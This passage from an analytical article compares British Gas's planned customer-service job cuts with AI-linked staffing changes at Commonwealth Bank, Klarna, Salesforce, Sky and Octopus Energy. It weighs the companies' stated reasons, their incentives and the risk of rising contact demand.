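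Neither forecast has clearly come true or failed yet. Commonwealth Bank abandoned its plan, and Klarna's hiring of freelancers closely resembles rehiring under another title. Salesforce has apparently done neither. Three companies are too few to show what half of all companies will do, and newspapers are more likely to report a reversal than a cut that lasts.

### How British Gas compares

| Company | Reduction | Main reason the company gave | Work that AI handles |
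|---|---|---|---|
| British Gas | About 14% of customer operations over two years | Changing customer behaviour | Not published |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 jobs, later restored | Voice bot | 2,000 calls a week, disputed |
| Klarna | 24% of the whole company in a year | AI, with leavers not replaced | Two-thirds of enquiries |
| Salesforce | 44% of support staff | AI agents | Half of conversations |
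| Sky | Up to 2,000 jobs | Customers moving online | Not published |
| Octopus Energy | None announced with Arlo | – | 4% of emails in the trial |

Of these companies, Sky is the most similar to British Gas. Both are large British consumer businesses that say customers have moved online, and neither credits a particular AI system with the cuts. Klarna and Salesforce boasted about what their AI could do. Both had a reason to, since Klarna was preparing to sell shares and Salesforce sells AI agents. Centrica has no such product to promote and some reason to play AI down. Its silence about the results of its chatbot, Cosmo, is therefore weaker evidence that the chatbot does little than Salesforce's silence would be.

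The case for cutting jobs at British Gas also looks stronger than the case at Commonwealth Bank. The bank relied on a small fall in calls that its staff disputed within weeks. Centrica reports a 20% fall in contact per customer over a year, and the GMB has not publicly challenged that figure. If the unions have call volumes from the consultation, they can check Centrica's figure as the bank's union did.

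Octopus's customer service work is the closest match to British Gas's, since its customers also ask about bills, meters and tariffs. But Octopus brought in generative AI when it was short of staff, whereas Centrica is cutting costs while its customer numbers fall slightly. Software that could help Octopus take on more customers with its existing staff could also let British Gas serve slightly fewer customers with fewer people.

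Klarna is a warning about the offshore roles, because a company can stop using contractors, or start again, without changing its own headcount. If British Gas cut too many jobs and then hired an outsourcing firm to help, Centrica could still report that it had made all 1,300 cuts.

Unlike Klarna and Salesforce, British Gas also faces the risk that demand for its advisers will jump when energy prices rise, as it did at Octopus during the energy crisis. A 25% increase in contact would cancel out the 20% fall. The price cap goes up in January, when some of the advisers will already have left.
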